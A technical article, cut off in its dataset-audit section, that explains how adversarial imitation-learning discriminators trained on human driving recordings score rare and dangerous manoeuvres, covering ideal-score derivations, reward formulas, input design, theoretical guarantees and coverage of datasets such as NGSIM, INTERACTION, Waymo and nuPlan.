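# Human driving as a learned prior: how well discriminators trained on recorded trajectories judge rare and dangerous situations

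## What a driving discriminator is and where it can go wrong

A driving discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish recorded human driving from driving generated by a computer program. It takes a description of a traffic situation and what one driver does in it, and outputs a discriminator score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the driving looks human. Developers of traffic simulators and automated vehicles use the score to measure naturalness, which is how closely the driving resembles that of people. Natural driving is not necessarily safe or legal. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that most driving datasets consist of uneventful traffic. It is therefore unclear what the score means when something unusual happens.

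Suppose a pallet falls from a truck on a motorway and the driver behind swerves across the lane line to miss it. A discriminator trained on ordinary traffic must score the swerve. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, lists unsecured cargo among the common kinds of debris and describes drivers who hit another road user or object while trying to avoid it. Nearly half of the deaths in debris crashes happen when drivers swerve, according to *Overlooked driving hazard leading to thousands of crashes*, a page by the American motoring organisation AAA. A swerve may also break a traffic rule and still be the right manoeuvre. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos, classes such manoeuvres as "illegal"-but-correct and adds that rare behaviours and rare objects often occur together.

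A human judge who saw the pallet would accept the swerve at once. Whether a discriminator would also accept it depends on how it learned what counts as human driving.

### From copying drivers to scoring them

The artificial driving comes from a policy, the rule or neural network that chooses a simulated or automated driver's actions in each situation. Policies that resemble human drivers often come from imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, the "expert". In driving, the observations are expert trajectories, recorded sequences of a human driver's positions and actions. These drivers are not necessarily proficient, since a camera above a motorway records whoever passes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that an agent that copies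 imperfect experts can reproduce their faults, particularly in edge cases.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to come close to the action a human took in each recorded situation. This works well where the recordings are dense. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe how it fails elsewhere. The network makes a small error, and the car edges towards the side of the road. People seldom drive there, so the recordings hold few examples of what to do next. The next action is a little worse, the car drifts further, and eventually it leaves the road. Kuefler and colleagues call these cascading errors, but the more common name is compounding errors.

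The failure appears only in closed-loop simulation, where each action changes the situation the driver faces next. Comparing the network with the recordings one moment at a time may reveal nothing wrong, because every comparison starts from a position that a human driver had reached. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) similarly note in their survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that simulated road users may match the recorded driving closely and still respond implausibly when the simulation departs from it.

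Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it over the whole drive. A drift towards the roadside reduces later reward, so the policy can learn to correct it. But nobody knows the reward that human drivers pursue, and Kuefler and colleagues point out that writing an accurate one by hand is often hard.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed using a classifier, called the discriminator, to supply the reward. The policy drives in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish its driving from the expert trajectories. The policy earns a high reward where the discriminator scores its driving as human. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and the cycle repeats until, ideally, none remain. In the plain form of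 the method, the policy never trains on the recordings themselves, because only the discriminator has access to real examples (*Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, 2023). The policy therefore learns about human driving only through the discriminator's score, so errors in the score affect what it learns.

Kuefler and colleagues count it as an advantage that a reward exists for every combination of situation and action, including unusual ones, whereas behaviour cloning has nothing to learn from outside the recorded examples. This is a real advantage, but having a reward for every situation doesn't guarantee that each reward is accurate. Ho and Ermon explain why some guesswork is unavoidable. A finite set of recordings omits most possible situations, and a policy that had to match the recordings exactly could never enter those situations, simply for lack of data. A practical method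 therefore has to tolerate some departures from the recordings. The way a discriminator's network extrapolates determines which departures it tolerates, and we cannot tell from the recordings whether that extrapolation agrees with what people would do.

People often call a discriminator used this way a prior. In statistics, a prior expresses what one assumes before looking at the evidence. Engineers use the word more loosely for a general preference carried into a new task. *AMP* (2021), a paper on animating simulated characters, gave the name "adversarial motion prior" to a discriminator trained on motion clips, by analogy with earlier "pose priors" in computer vision. That discriminator scores a movement's general similarity to the whole collection, without comparing it to any one clip, and the same prior can be used for several tasks. In driving, the swerve around the pallet has to resemble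 human driving in whatever general way the discriminator has learned to measure, but it need not match any recorded swerve. A human driving prior is any model learned from recorded driving that favours human-like behaviour. Cloned policies and models that predict trajectories can therefore also be priors, but findings about them do not automatically hold for discriminators.

### Three uses of the score

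Driving discriminators can be used to train the simulated vehicles in traffic simulators. Rahmani and colleagues observe that popular simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car follows its recorded path even when the automated vehicle does something the original traffic never faced. A policy trained against a discriminator can react to what the automated vehicle does. For example, *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses a discriminator's reward to guide simulated road users towards realistic actions.

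Developers can also train the automated vehicle's own driving this way, as *Parallelized and Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Safety-Critical Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in their paper on *nuReasoning*, a dataset of difficult driving scenes, that most systems which turn sensor data directly into driving still learn mainly by imitation in the broad sense, copying expert trajectories. They add that this can limit the systems in rare situations.

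The last use is generating hard tests. An adversarial driver is a simulated road user trained to create difficulty for the automated vehicle under test. If its reward depends on collisions alone, it may just ram the vehicle. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives head-on and rear-to-rear collisions as examples of the counter-intuitive scenarios that result. *RCG* (2025) reports that even methods that pick manoeuvres from a learned model of traffic often produce unrealistic adversaries when they put too much weight on causing a near-collision. A failure against such an adversary is poor evidence about the vehicle. Hao and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for naturalness as well as danger. Their discriminator contributes to the naturalness reward indirectly. It is used to train a GAIL driver, and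 the reward measures how far the adversary's choice of actions departs from that driver's.

These users want different things from the same kind of model. A simulator needs to reproduce human driving, including bad habits, in the proportions found in real traffic. The developer of an automated car wants it to behave like a human driver but without the crashes, while a tester mainly wants the difficult, unusual things that human drivers do.

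### Rare driving and dangerous driving

Discussions of automated driving often use the term "long tail" for both rarity and danger. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) notes that the term has no clear definition, though it usually refers to the endless supply of improbable situations that are also safety-critical. Rarity and danger are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. Following another car at a comfortable distance is common and usually safe, while tailgating is common and dangerous. A U-turn in an empty plaza is rare in most recordings and can be entirely safe, and driving against traffic on a motorway is both rare and dangerous.

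For the tailgating case, AAA's *Aggression Behind the Wheel is Contagious* (2025) reports a survey in which nearly all licensed drivers admitted to at least one aggressive behaviour in the past year. The behaviours included honking as well as tailgating, so the result does not show how many of the drivers tailgate. The AAA Foundation's *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (2025) adds that aggressive driving contributes to a substantial number of crashes each year. The U-turn case has a parallel in the systems that recognise objects on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not necessarily a difficult one for these systems, even if nobody saw it during development.

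Researchers do not always keep the distinction. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) defines abnormal driving as everything uncommon and rare, but includes tailgating alongside leaving the road and driving the wrong way. Huang and colleagues are more careful when they select difficult scenes for their dataset. They require an unusual object or road user that also makes the recorded vehicle brake, yield, change lane or otherwise alter what it does. By that rule, the pallet in the lane would count, but not one lying on the verge.

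In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) tested how closely unusual driving corresponds to risky driving. They trained a network to predict how cars move on a stretch of American freeway, treated large prediction errors as a sign of unusual driving, and compared the results with standard indicators of risk, such as the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. More unusual scenes tended to be riskier, but the agreement was modest. The indicators may explain part of the gap, because they mostly cover two vehicles at a time and can miss danger that arises among several. The network is a predictor rather than a discriminator, but the same caution about equating unusual driving with danger applies to any score based on resemblance to recorded traffic.

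A discriminator receives no label for danger. It learns from what appears in the recordings and in the policy's driving, so it may well correctly score tailgating as human and give a harmless U-turn a low score. Benchmarks that grade simulated traffic by its likeness to recordings have the same problem. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes how one such benchmark gave safer strategies lower scores because they departed from flawed recorded behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which adopts that benchmark's scoring, calls collisions and road departures unambiguous signs of unrealistic driving, since people almost never produce them. That is reasonable for traffic in bulk, where a simulator full of crashes is plainly wrong, but it fails for a single event because real people do crash.

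### Two errors, and a case that is neither

The score can be wrong in two directions.

| Error | What happens | Example | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection | Behaviour that a person would plausibly show scores as unnatural | The swerve around the pallet gets a low score | Simulated drivers lose their emergency manoeuvres, and tests leave out events that occur on real roads |
| False acceptance | Behaviour that no person would show, or that is physically impossible, scores as natural | A car that jumps sideways into the next lane gets a high score | A policy learns to drive that way, or a vehicle fails a test against an opponent that could not exist |

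*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a discriminator can falsely reject realistic driving. One simulated car drives realistically while a nearby car collides with a third. The discriminator's input for the first car includes its neighbours, and recordings rarely contain such a collision, so the first car receives a low score even though it had no part in the accident. The problem grows with the number of neighbours in the input.

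The pallet could cause trouble in the opposite way, by being absent from the input. Kuefler and colleagues and Hao and colleagues built discriminators that take in the car's own motion, its position in the lane and the vehicles around it, so the pallet would not be included. Based on those inputs, the driver would appear to swerve across a lane line for no reason. A low score would be reasonable given that information, but it would wrongly reject what the driver did.

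False acceptance is harder to observe directly. The best GAIL policy of Kuefler and colleagues alternated between slight left and slight right steering on straight road more than people do, which suggests that the discriminator accepted this behavior as human. But the discriminator may have scored it low, and training may have failed to remove it from the policy.

A discriminator can be right to give unusual behaviour a high score. Cutting in late and close to reach an exit is unpleasant, but people do it, so a discriminator that leaves it unpenalised has made no error. This is useful for generating tests, because an automated vehicle will meet such drivers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) deliberately uses manoeuvres of this sort, with adversarial drivers that seek out behaviour that is plausible but improbable under a standard model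 of traffic. The same tolerance may be a hazard in training the car's own driving. A policy that only imitates should cut in about as seldom as people do. If its developer also rewards fast progress, however, the reward favours late cut-ins, and a prior that accepts them does not discourage them.

A high score for the late cut-in may mean that the recordings contain enough similar manoeuvres for the discriminator to have learned that people make them. It may also mean that the recordings contain nothing similar and the network happened to extrapolate to a high score. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and a low score for the swerve is just as ambiguous. Scores are informative about a situation if the actions people would plausibly take there score higher than the ones they wouldn't. For which situations is this true, and how could someone with only the recordings, the discriminator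 and a simulator tell?

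## Training the discriminator and reading its score

A discriminator learns by comparing human recordings with driving the current policy has just produced, so its score depends on both. The same swerve can score close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which policy the discriminator trained against.

### One round of training

GAIL repeats five steps.

1. The training program draws a batch of segments from the human recordings. A segment can be a single moment, consisting of a situation and the driver's action in it, or a few seconds of driving.
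2. The program lets the policy drive in the simulator and stores segments of the result. Engineers call this a rollout.
3. It adjusts the discriminator's weights so that the human segments score closer to 1 and the policy's segments closer to 0.
4. It scores the policy's segments with the updated discriminator and converts each score into a reward.
5. It adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, then starts again with fresh rollouts.

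Ho and Ermon make one small change to the discriminator in each round. They also restrict how far the policy can move, because rewards estimated from a limited number of rollouts are noisy and a large step could make the policy worse.

GAIL borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator in much the same way. As Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so the training program can't directly calculate how each weight of the policy affects the discriminator's score, as it can for a GAN's generator. The policy has to learn from rewards by trial and error instead.

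Write s for the situation, a for the action and D(s, a) for the score, with 1 meaning human. Training then pushes one quantity in two directions:

V = E_human[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

E_human is the average over human segments, E_policy is the average over the policy's segments, and the logarithms are natural. Step 3 raises V by changing the discriminator, and step 5 lowers it by changing the policy. Ho and Ermon's full objective also has a term that favours varied actions, but they switched it off for all but one of their test tasks. Kuefler and colleagues use the labels given here, but Ho and Ermon label the policy's driving 1 and the expert's 0, so a reader comparing the papers has to swap D and 1 − D.

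### What the ideal score measures

Suppose that the recordings were unlimited and that the discriminator could take any value for each combination of situation and action. Let p_human be the frequency of one combination in human driving and p_policy its frequency in the policy's driving. That combination contributes

p_human · log D + p_policy · log(1 − D)

to V. The contribution is largest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which means p_human / D = p_policy / (1 − D). Solving for D gives the ideal score:

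D = p_human / (p_human + p_policy)

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) state the same formula for GANs in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* and note that computing it exactly is infeasible. The formula also assumes that the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and policy segments. With ten policy segments for every human one, p_policy would be multiplied by ten.

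Suppose a hard swerve occurs in 1 of every 100,000 human segments. If the policy swerves in 1 of 100 segments, the ideal score for a swerve is 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01), or about 0.001. If the policy swerves as often as people do, the score is 0.5. If it swerves in 1 of 10 million segments, the score is about 0.99.

The human data and the manoeuvre are the same in all three cases, and only the policy's habits have changed. The score of 0.001 is the probability that a swerve came from the recordings, given that each segment is equally likely to be drawn from the recordings or from the policy. It measures how common swerves are in the recordings compared with the policy's driving, so a low score doesn't mean that a person would be unlikely to swerve here or that the swerve was clumsy.

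The score depends on how often a situation occurs as well as how often drivers take a given action in it, which matters for anyone who simulates danger on purpose. Suppose people meet a pallet in the lane in 1 of a million segments and swerve half the time. A developer builds a simulator in which a pallet appears in 1 of 100 segments, and the policy also swerves half the time. The policy responds to a pallet exactly as people do, yet the ideal score for the swerve is about 0.0001, because pallets are 10,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road. Kuefler and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting every simulation from a recorded moment of traffic, so that the policy begins in situations people actually met, but this can't be done for a situation nobody recorded.

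The discriminator's score becomes less informative as training succeeds. Once a GAN's generated and real distributions coincide, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 wherever either has any probability (*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019). A discriminator at that point gives a swerve, a lane change and steady cruising the same score.

Driving that people produce and the policy never does should score 1, and driving that only the policy produces should score 0. Where both frequencies are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and no value of D is better than another. The network still outputs a score there, based on how it extrapolates from other segments. If neither the recordings nor the rollouts contain a car sliding sideways on ice, a score of 0.02 for the slide has no more basis than a score of 0.98.

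With real data this gap is larger than the true frequencies suggest, because the discriminator learns about human driving only from the recorded segments. A set of 100,000 independent human segments might contain one hard swerve on average, but it would still have a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the ideal score for a hard swerve drops from 0.5 to 0, even if the policy swerves as often as humans do.

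### Turning the score into a reward

Step 4 needs a formula that converts D into a reward, and three are common. The table applies each to the swerve.

| How often the policy swerves | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 segments | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the human rate) | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | 4.6 |

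All three formulas give more reward when the policy swerves too seldom than when it swerves too often, so they all push it towards the human rate, but they differ in where they push hardest. Compared with swerving at the human rate, swerving a thousand times too often lowers the reward by only 0.69 under −log(1 − D), the formula in the original GAIL, but by 6.2 under log D. Something no human would do, with a score near 0, earns almost nothing under −log(1 − D) but incurs a very large penalty under log D. A policy trained with −log(1 − D) can therefore make an occasional impossible manoeuvre and still collect a high total reward if the rest of the drive earns enough.

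The formula −log(1 − D) has no upper limit and rises ever more steeply as D approaches 1. The combined formula, log D − log(1 − D), equals the logarithm of p_human / p_policy when D is ideal, so it treats behaviour the policy overuses and behaviour it underuses symmetrically. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes −log(1 − D) as mainly encouraging underused behaviour, log D as mainly discouraging overused behaviour, and the combined formula as doing both.

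The policy receives a reward only for what it does during a rollout, so a high score for a rare manoeuvre has no effect if the policy never attempts it. If it swerves in 1 of 10 million segments and the rollouts amount to a million segments, it will probably never swerve and so never receive the 4.6 in the bottom row of the table.

The sign of the reward also matters, because many driving simulations stop when the car crashes or leaves the road. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so a longer drive earns more regardless of its quality, while log D is always negative, so the policy can limit its loss by ending the drive early. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the second problem with the combined formula. The discriminator usually distinguished the policy's driving from recorded driving, which made the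 average reward negative, and the simulated vehicles learned to leave the track immediately. Adding 5 to the reward at every step fixed the problem.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues measured the effect of this bias in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, including walking, opening a door and hammering a nail. On tasks where longer episodes went with better performance, the reward formula −log(1 − D) did much better than the others. This advantage disappeared when they added a technique that neither rewards nor penalizes ending an episode early, so it had come largely from the bias rather than from imitation. This is a reason for caution about low crash rates in driving, because a policy that earns a positive reward for every second it stays on the road has an incentive to avoid crashing even if the discriminator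 has learned little about how people avoid crashes.

With the bias removed, the combined formula worked best with demonstrations from another program, and −log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from people. Driving recordings also come from people, but the second result is weak evidence for choosing a driving reward because only two of the ten tasks used human demonstrations and neither involved a vehicle.

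Other formulas can reverse the incentive. FAIRL, which Orsini and colleagues tested, would give about −461 in the bottom row, a large penalty for a swerve that people make a hundred times as often as the policy does. It performed much worse than the rest in their first experiment. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better formula, and the result outperformed these established ones on simulated walking tasks and simple video games.

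### What the discriminator can detect

The discriminator's score can depend only on the input the designer chooses. If that input includes situations but not actions, it shows the car's position and speed but not what the driver is doing with the steering or brakes. Orsini and colleagues found that including actions helped slightly, though leaving them out worked better in the door-opening task with human demonstrations.

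A discriminator that sees only a single moment also cannot judge anything that unfolds over time. Kuefler and colleagues gave their networks 51 numbers describing the present, with no record of the previous action. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on at least two successive accelerations, so their discriminator could not measure it. Their best policy matched human jerk poorly, as one would expect. It also matched human turn rates poorly, but the missing history does not explain this, because the turn rate is part of the action and the discriminator could compare it moment by moment.

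At any single moment, a swerve may be hard to tell from a brisk lane change. A window of several seconds would show the whole swerve, including whether the driver regained control and returned to the lane. But longer windows vary in more ways, so each kind has fewer close matches in the recordings, which leaves the discriminator with less human evidence about each emergency manoeuvre.

Some inputs make the classification too easy. A policy in training varies its actions at random to explore, and human actions do not vary in the same way. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that their discriminator could identify the policy's driving by this random variation, so they added noise of the same size to the human actions during discriminator training. The preprocessing of their dataset also sets the acceleration and steering angle of stationary vehicles to exactly zero, and the policy did not reproduce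 the resulting peak at zero acceleration. A discriminator may treat these exact zeros as a sign of human driving, although they come from the preprocessing.

Designers often rescale each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Orsini and colleagues found that this could help or harm, and often mattered more than the choice of reward formula. If the mean and standard deviation come from the human recordings alone, rescaling magnifies small changes in quantities that hardly vary in ordinary traffic, and a swerve can produce values far outside the range on which the network trained.

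The network's capacity, roughly how complicated a function it can represent, determines how finely it can separate human from artificial driving. Designers limit it with regularisation, techniques that discourage overcomplicated functions. A common one is the gradient penalty, which discourages scores that change too steeply when the input changes slightly. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), Xu, Li and Yu got better results in three simulated locomotion tasks with a moderate penalty than with none or a very strong one. Orsini and colleagues found that regularisation mattered only in the harder tasks, and that general-purpose methods often did as well as those designed for adversarial training.

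Regularisation that lets a discriminator's score change only gradually makes its extrapolation to rare driving less erratic, but does not make it correct. A swerve must receive a score close to that of the segments most similar to it. If those are ordinary lane changes, the swerve scores well, but a sideways jump that no car could perform may score well too. If they are a bad policy's crashes, the swerve scores poorly.

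The structure of the network can also remove part of the score's dependence on the policy. Konstantinidis and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that tries to recover the reward behind the expert's behaviour. Their discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is the output of a trained network and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action in that situation, which the program already knows. Setting this equal to the ideal score shows what f should learn. If people and the policy meet each situation equally often, exp(f) is the probability that a person would take the action there. It would be the same for all three policies in the table, however often each one swerved. That is closer to what a developer wants, though still a frequency, and it goes wrong if the policy meets different situations from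 people. The structure does not always help, either. In the experiments by Orsini and colleagues it significantly hurt performance.

A developer can keep retraining the discriminator alongside the policy, as GAIL does, or freeze it and use it as a fixed measure. Retraining keeps the comparison current, but scores from different rounds mean different things because p_policy has changed. A rise in the average score may mean that the policy improved or that the discriminator got worse. A frozen discriminator gives consistent scores, but they are all relative to the policy it last trained against. The discriminator may have learned to detect only crude errors if that policy was crude, and may have little left to detect if the policy was nearly perfect.

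A developer may use a frozen discriminator to grade a different automated driver, whose behaviour belongs to neither of the collections the discriminator compared. The ideal score then shows only whether each action was more typical of the recordings or of the old policy, and it gives no information about actions found in neither.

### What theory guarantees

The derivation of the ideal score assumed a discriminator of unlimited capacity and an unlimited supply of data. With an ideal discriminator, GAN training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Arora and colleagues studied GANs without those assumptions and proved that this measure can fail badly on finite samples. The divergence between a smooth bell-shaped distribution and any finite sample drawn from it is at its maximum.

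In driving terms, an unlimited discriminator could memorise every recorded segment and reject everything else, including the same motorist's commute the next morning. Limited capacity prevents this. Arora and colleagues replace the divergence with what they call the neural net distance. In its simplest form, it is the largest difference in average score that any network of a given design can produce between two collections:

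d(human, policy) = max over D of | E_human[D] − E_policy[D] |

They proved that the distance measured on samples stays within a tolerance ε of the true distance once the number of samples reaches roughly p · log(p/ε) / ε², where p is the number of adjustable weights in the network. With that many samples, networks that can hardly separate the samples can also hardly separate the full distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) similarly concludes that the guarantee holds when the set of discriminators is small enough, regardless of the generator's size.

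By the same argument, Arora and colleagues showed that networks with p weights cannot reliably distinguish a full distribution from a fixed list of about p/ε² samples from it, where ε is the tolerance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a discriminator with 10,000 weights and a tolerance of 0.1 could fail to detect that a policy was replaying a list of a million segments, which might contain no emergency manoeuvre at all. More recordings do not help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a small distance can therefore mean either that the two distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

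These results assume independent samples, like unrelated photographs, but successive moments of a drive depend on each other. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to trajectories. For n trajectories of T steps each, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nT/ζ), where ζ corrects for the dependence between steps. The error also grows with the complexity of the discriminators. The proof requires that the influence of earlier moments fades quickly and that the statistics of the driving stay constant over time. The second condition fits some recordings badly, such as the motorway data that Kuefler and colleagues used, in which traffic goes from free-flowing to fully congested.

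Xu and colleagues connect the discriminator to how well the policy performs. Their bound has the form

performance gap ≤ (C / (1 − γ)) × (policy error + estimation error + optimisation error)

where the gap is how far the policy falls short of the expert on the expert's true reward. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Policy error comes from a policy network that cannot represent human driving well enough, estimation error from limited data, and optimisation error from imperfect training. C measures how hard it is to build the true reward by combining discriminators from the chosen class.

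Simpler discriminators reduce the estimation error but can increase C. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of discriminators that assign the same score to everything, which makes the distance between human and artificial driving zero however badly the policy drives. The bound also requires that some combination of discriminators can reproduce the true reward. If the input omits the pallet, no combination can reward steering around it, and the guarantee does not apply.

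Xu and colleagues derive bounds that favour GAIL over behaviour cloning. In these bounds, GAIL's performance gap grows in proportion to the number of steps that matter, while cloning's grows with the square of that number. With γ = 0.99, the factors are 100 and 10,000. The squared growth reflects the compounding errors that send a cloned policy off the road. Xu and colleagues caution that this result does not make GAIL better overall, and in their experiments cloning was competitive when demonstrations were plentiful.

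More demonstrations help, but the number required can be large. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a known result for a world with a finite number of distinct situations |S| and an expert who always acts the same way in each. Ignoring logarithms, H^(3/2) · |S| / ε demonstrations are sufficient, where H is the number of steps in a drive and ε is the tolerated shortfall. Traffic has no finite list of situations, and people don't always act the same way in the same situation. The formula still shows that when experience in one situation reveals nothing about another, the demonstrations needed grow in proportion to the number of situations. A driving discriminator can need fewer only by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions, and that assumption is least secure in an emergency.

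All these guarantees concern averages over the whole distribution, so an event as rare as the swerve barely affects them. They support using a discriminator to compare sets of ordinary driving data, but do not establish that its score for any one manoeuvre is right.

### Highway driving in 2017 and since

Kuefler and colleagues applied GAIL to real driving early on, using the public NGSIM recordings of two Californian motorways, US Highway 101 and Interstate 80. Each covers 45 minutes of traffic on a stretch of road 500 to 640 metres long and gives vehicle positions ten times a second. The policy controlled one car at a time and sensed surrounding vehicles through 20 simulated beams with a range of 100 metres. Three further inputs flagged a collision, driving off the road and driving in reverse. Normal motorway driving would rarely if ever set these flags, so the discriminator could easily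 use them to recognise the policy's worst failures.

Each simulation ran for 100 steps at ten steps a second, and ended early if the car collided, left the road or reversed. The other cars followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid rear-ending the simulated car. To test the policies, Kuefler and colleagues simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each and compared GAIL with cloned policies, simpler statistical models and a controller with hand-written rules.

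The GAIL policies had considerably lower collision and off-road rates than the other learned models. Kuefler and colleagues published the rates as a chart without exact figures. Only GAIL and the rule-based controller stayed on the road for long stretches. GAIL also came closest to the human rate of lane changes, but cloning was more accurate over about the first two seconds.

The rule-based controller collided about as often as the best GAIL policy, although its rules should prevent collisions. Kuefler and colleagues suspect this happened because the replayed cars could not respond fully when the simulated car left its recorded path. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the absolute collision rates, but it still favours models that stay close to the recorded path.

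The best GAIL policy matched the recordings more closely than the other models on every traffic measure except hard braking, an emergency response that a safety test would need. It braked hard less often than people do because it rarely took extreme actions. An ideal discriminator would give a high score to a manoeuvre that people make more often than the policy does, so the reward should have encouraged more hard braking. The policy may have tried it too seldom to learn from the reward, because it chose each action at random from a bell curve around a preferred value, and hard braking would usually lie far out in the tail.

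Later models replace the recorded traffic with simulated drivers that react to one another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe two extensions of GAIL, one in which many cars share a single policy and one that adds penalties for undesirable driving. According to *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), the penalties reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking on the NGSIM motorways.

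In a recent example, Konstantinidis and colleagues simulated traffic in which every vehicle uses a copy of the same policy. The networks take in nearby vehicles, road markings and boundaries, so the model can handle different road layouts. The recordings came from the INTERACTION dataset and cover 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, merges and junctions without signals. After ten seconds of simulation, 0.65% of the vehicles trained with a discriminator had collided and 0.23% had left the track, compared with 10.61% and 5.88% of those trained by behaviour cloning. These figures are averages over seven training runs of each model. All the simulated vehicles react to each other, so the collision rates cannot have been inflated by replayed vehicles that do not react.

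Vehicles trained with a discriminator were far less likely to crash than those trained by cloning, but they matched a particular person's path only slightly better, with an average position error of 13.63 metres compared with 14.35 metres. Part of the safety gain may come from the constant reward of 5 per step, which favours staying on the road whatever the discriminator's score.

Konstantinidis and colleagues excluded recorded situations in which they could not assign a vehicle a route, for example because it made an illegal turn. People do make such turns, but p_human for them is close to zero in the filtered data. If the policy makes one, an ideal discriminator trained on those data will score it as artificial.

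## Checking which situations the driving records cover

Preparing the recordings for training can remove real behaviour, as it did with those illegal turns. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs to count the relevant situations in the recordings behind it and find out what happened to them before training.

The audit should start from the situations the score must judge, because a search that starts from the data will miss any situation the data lack. For the swerve around the pallet, an auditor would look for scenes with an obstacle in the lane and note whether each driver swerved, braked or hit it. The auditor should also count separate drivers, sites and days, because ten swerves by ten drivers on different roads are much better evidence than ten overlapping clips of one swerve. The auditor must also check that the discriminator's input includes the obstacle and that no cleaning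 step deleted the manoeuvre or smoothed it out.

### What the main datasets contain

Researchers who model traffic often use four public datasets. NGSIM and INTERACTION come from cameras that look down on a fixed site and record everyone who passes. Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan come from sensor-equipped cars that record their own motion and that of nearby road users.

| Dataset | Amount | Places | Roads | Conflicts |
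|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorways) | 1.5 hours of video, 9,206 vehicles | 2 sites in California | Busy urban motorway | Very few near-collisions |
| INTERACTION | 16.5 hours of video, 40,054 vehicles | 11 sites in 4 countries | Roundabouts, junctions, merges | Near-collisions and one slight collision |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 hours in 20-second clips | 6 American cities, 1,750 km of road | City and suburban streets | Clips chosen for interactions, some at close range |
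| nuPlan | 1,282 hours | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | City streets on planned routes | 73 labelled scenario types, driven by staff told to drive safely |

The NGSIM motorway data were recorded on one June morning in Los Angeles (Federal Highway Administration, *US Highway 101 Dataset*, 2007) and one April afternoon near San Francisco (Federal Highway Administration, *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*, 2006). Krajewski, Bock and colleagues found in *The highD Dataset* (2018) that no vehicle in these data averaged more than 75 km/h, although the speed limit was 105 km/h. A swerve at full motorway speed is therefore out-of-distribution for a discriminator trained on NGSIM.

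INTERACTION is more varied, but its vehicles are spread unevenly across sites. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lists 7,496 vehicles at one American roundabout and 227 at a Chinese one. The American roundabout and one American junction supply 45% of all the vehicles, so a discriminator trained on the whole set would depend heavily on those two sites.

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues built the Waymo dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) by searching a far larger collection for merges, unprotected turns, close encounters, high accelerations and similar events. This improves coverage but changes how often events appear. If the search made swerves ten times as common in the dataset as on the road, and a policy swerved exactly as often as people do, an ideal discriminator would score each of its swerves 10/11, or 0.91, and the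 reward would push the policy to swerve more.

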